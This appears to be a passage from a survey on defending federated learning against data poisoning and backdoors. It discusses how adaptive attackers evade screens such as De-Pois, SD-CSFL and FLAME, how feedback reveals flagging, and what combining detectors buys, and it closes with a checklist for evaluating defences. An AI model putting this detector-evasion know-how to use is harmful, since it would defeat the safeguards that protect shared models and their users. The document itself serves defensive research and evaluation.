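A coordinator can keep its test data or its detector secret, but this may achieve little. In the attack that broke De-Pois, attackers who saw only the networks' outputs did almost as well as those who saw everything inside. Making new random choices for each test works better. Adaptive attackers always evaded Xu and colleagues' original meta-classifier, but the version with random parameters was much harder to evade.

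The coordinator should make these random choices after the contributions arrive, so that the attacker cannot optimise against them. A screen like SD-CSFL, for example, could generate new images in every round. However, new images do not help against a well-hidden backdoor unless some of them contain the trigger.

Feedback also helps attackers. A contributor that does not receive SD-CSFL's next shared model can tell that the coordinator has flagged it. The coordinator can send a noisy copy instead, partly to hide the flag, but two attackers could still discover it by comparing their copies. Alharbi and colleagues report that the noise made accuracy fluctuate and sometimes raised the attack success rate a little. PoisonedFL's attackers could tell from the shared model alone whether their updates were getting through.

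Another response is to run several detectors. If two detectors each catch 60% of the poison and make independent errors, flagging whatever either one flags catches 84%. If each has a false positive rate of 5%, the combined rate is 9.75%. An adaptive attacker looks for poison that passes both detectors, so the 84% figure no longer holds. The false positive rate is still 9.75%, so the coordinator may flag more honest contributions without catching any more poison.

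Combining detectors is more likely to help when evading one makes it harder to evade another. FLAME combines clustering, clipping and noise, and PoisonedFL had its smallest effect against this defense, raising the error on a dataset of customer purchases from 12% to 28%. The same combination failed on CIFAR-10. PCDM got past detectors based on distance, direction and distribution, but Sun and colleagues tested it against each one separately, so nobody knows whether it would get past all of them together.

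The best argument for screening is that it can weaken an attack even when it fails to catch the attacker. In the notation used earlier, the coordinator wants the largest possible $H(c)$ under the constraint to be small.

The generative attacks provide some evidence of a trade-off between realism and damage. When Sun and colleagues trained PCDM's generator for longer, the poison became more realistic and harder to detect, but it did less damage. PoiCGAN's success rate also fell once its generated images came too close to real ones.

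Steinhardt and colleagues used the idea to set a limit on the damage that a whole class of attacks can do. But the limit was much weaker for film reviews than for images, and both Koh and colleagues' attacks and PoisonedFL did severe harm while passing the screens they were tested against. How much screening weakens an attack therefore has to be measured for each screen and dataset.

### A checklist for judging a claimed defence

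1. Did the researchers optimise an attack against this defence's own score? The attacker's objective or constraints should contain that score. The label "adaptive" is not enough.
2. What did the attacker know? It should at least know the method. Results with a known threshold and known test data should appear separately from results where these were secret.
3. Could an attacker rebuild the test? This is possible if the test data are public, or if they come from models that every contributor receives.
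4. Did the tests include a backdoor whose owner retrains on clean data and does not enlarge its update? Enlarged updates are much easier to catch.
5. When did the attackers act? Some should start in the first round, some should alternate between honest and malicious rounds, and some should push in one direction throughout.
6. Do the numbers fit the rule? A rule that flags half of the contributors cannot also have a false positive rate of 3% when most of them are honest.
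7. What happened when everybody was honest and the data were uneven? The false positive rate should appear separately for contributors with unusual data.
8. How much harm did the undetected attacks do? The comparison should include the same training run without a screen, and one that removes the same number of contributions at random.
9. Which assumption separates poison from honest data, and did anyone test the defence with that assumption broken?
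10. Has another team reproduced the result from released code, using attacks of its own?
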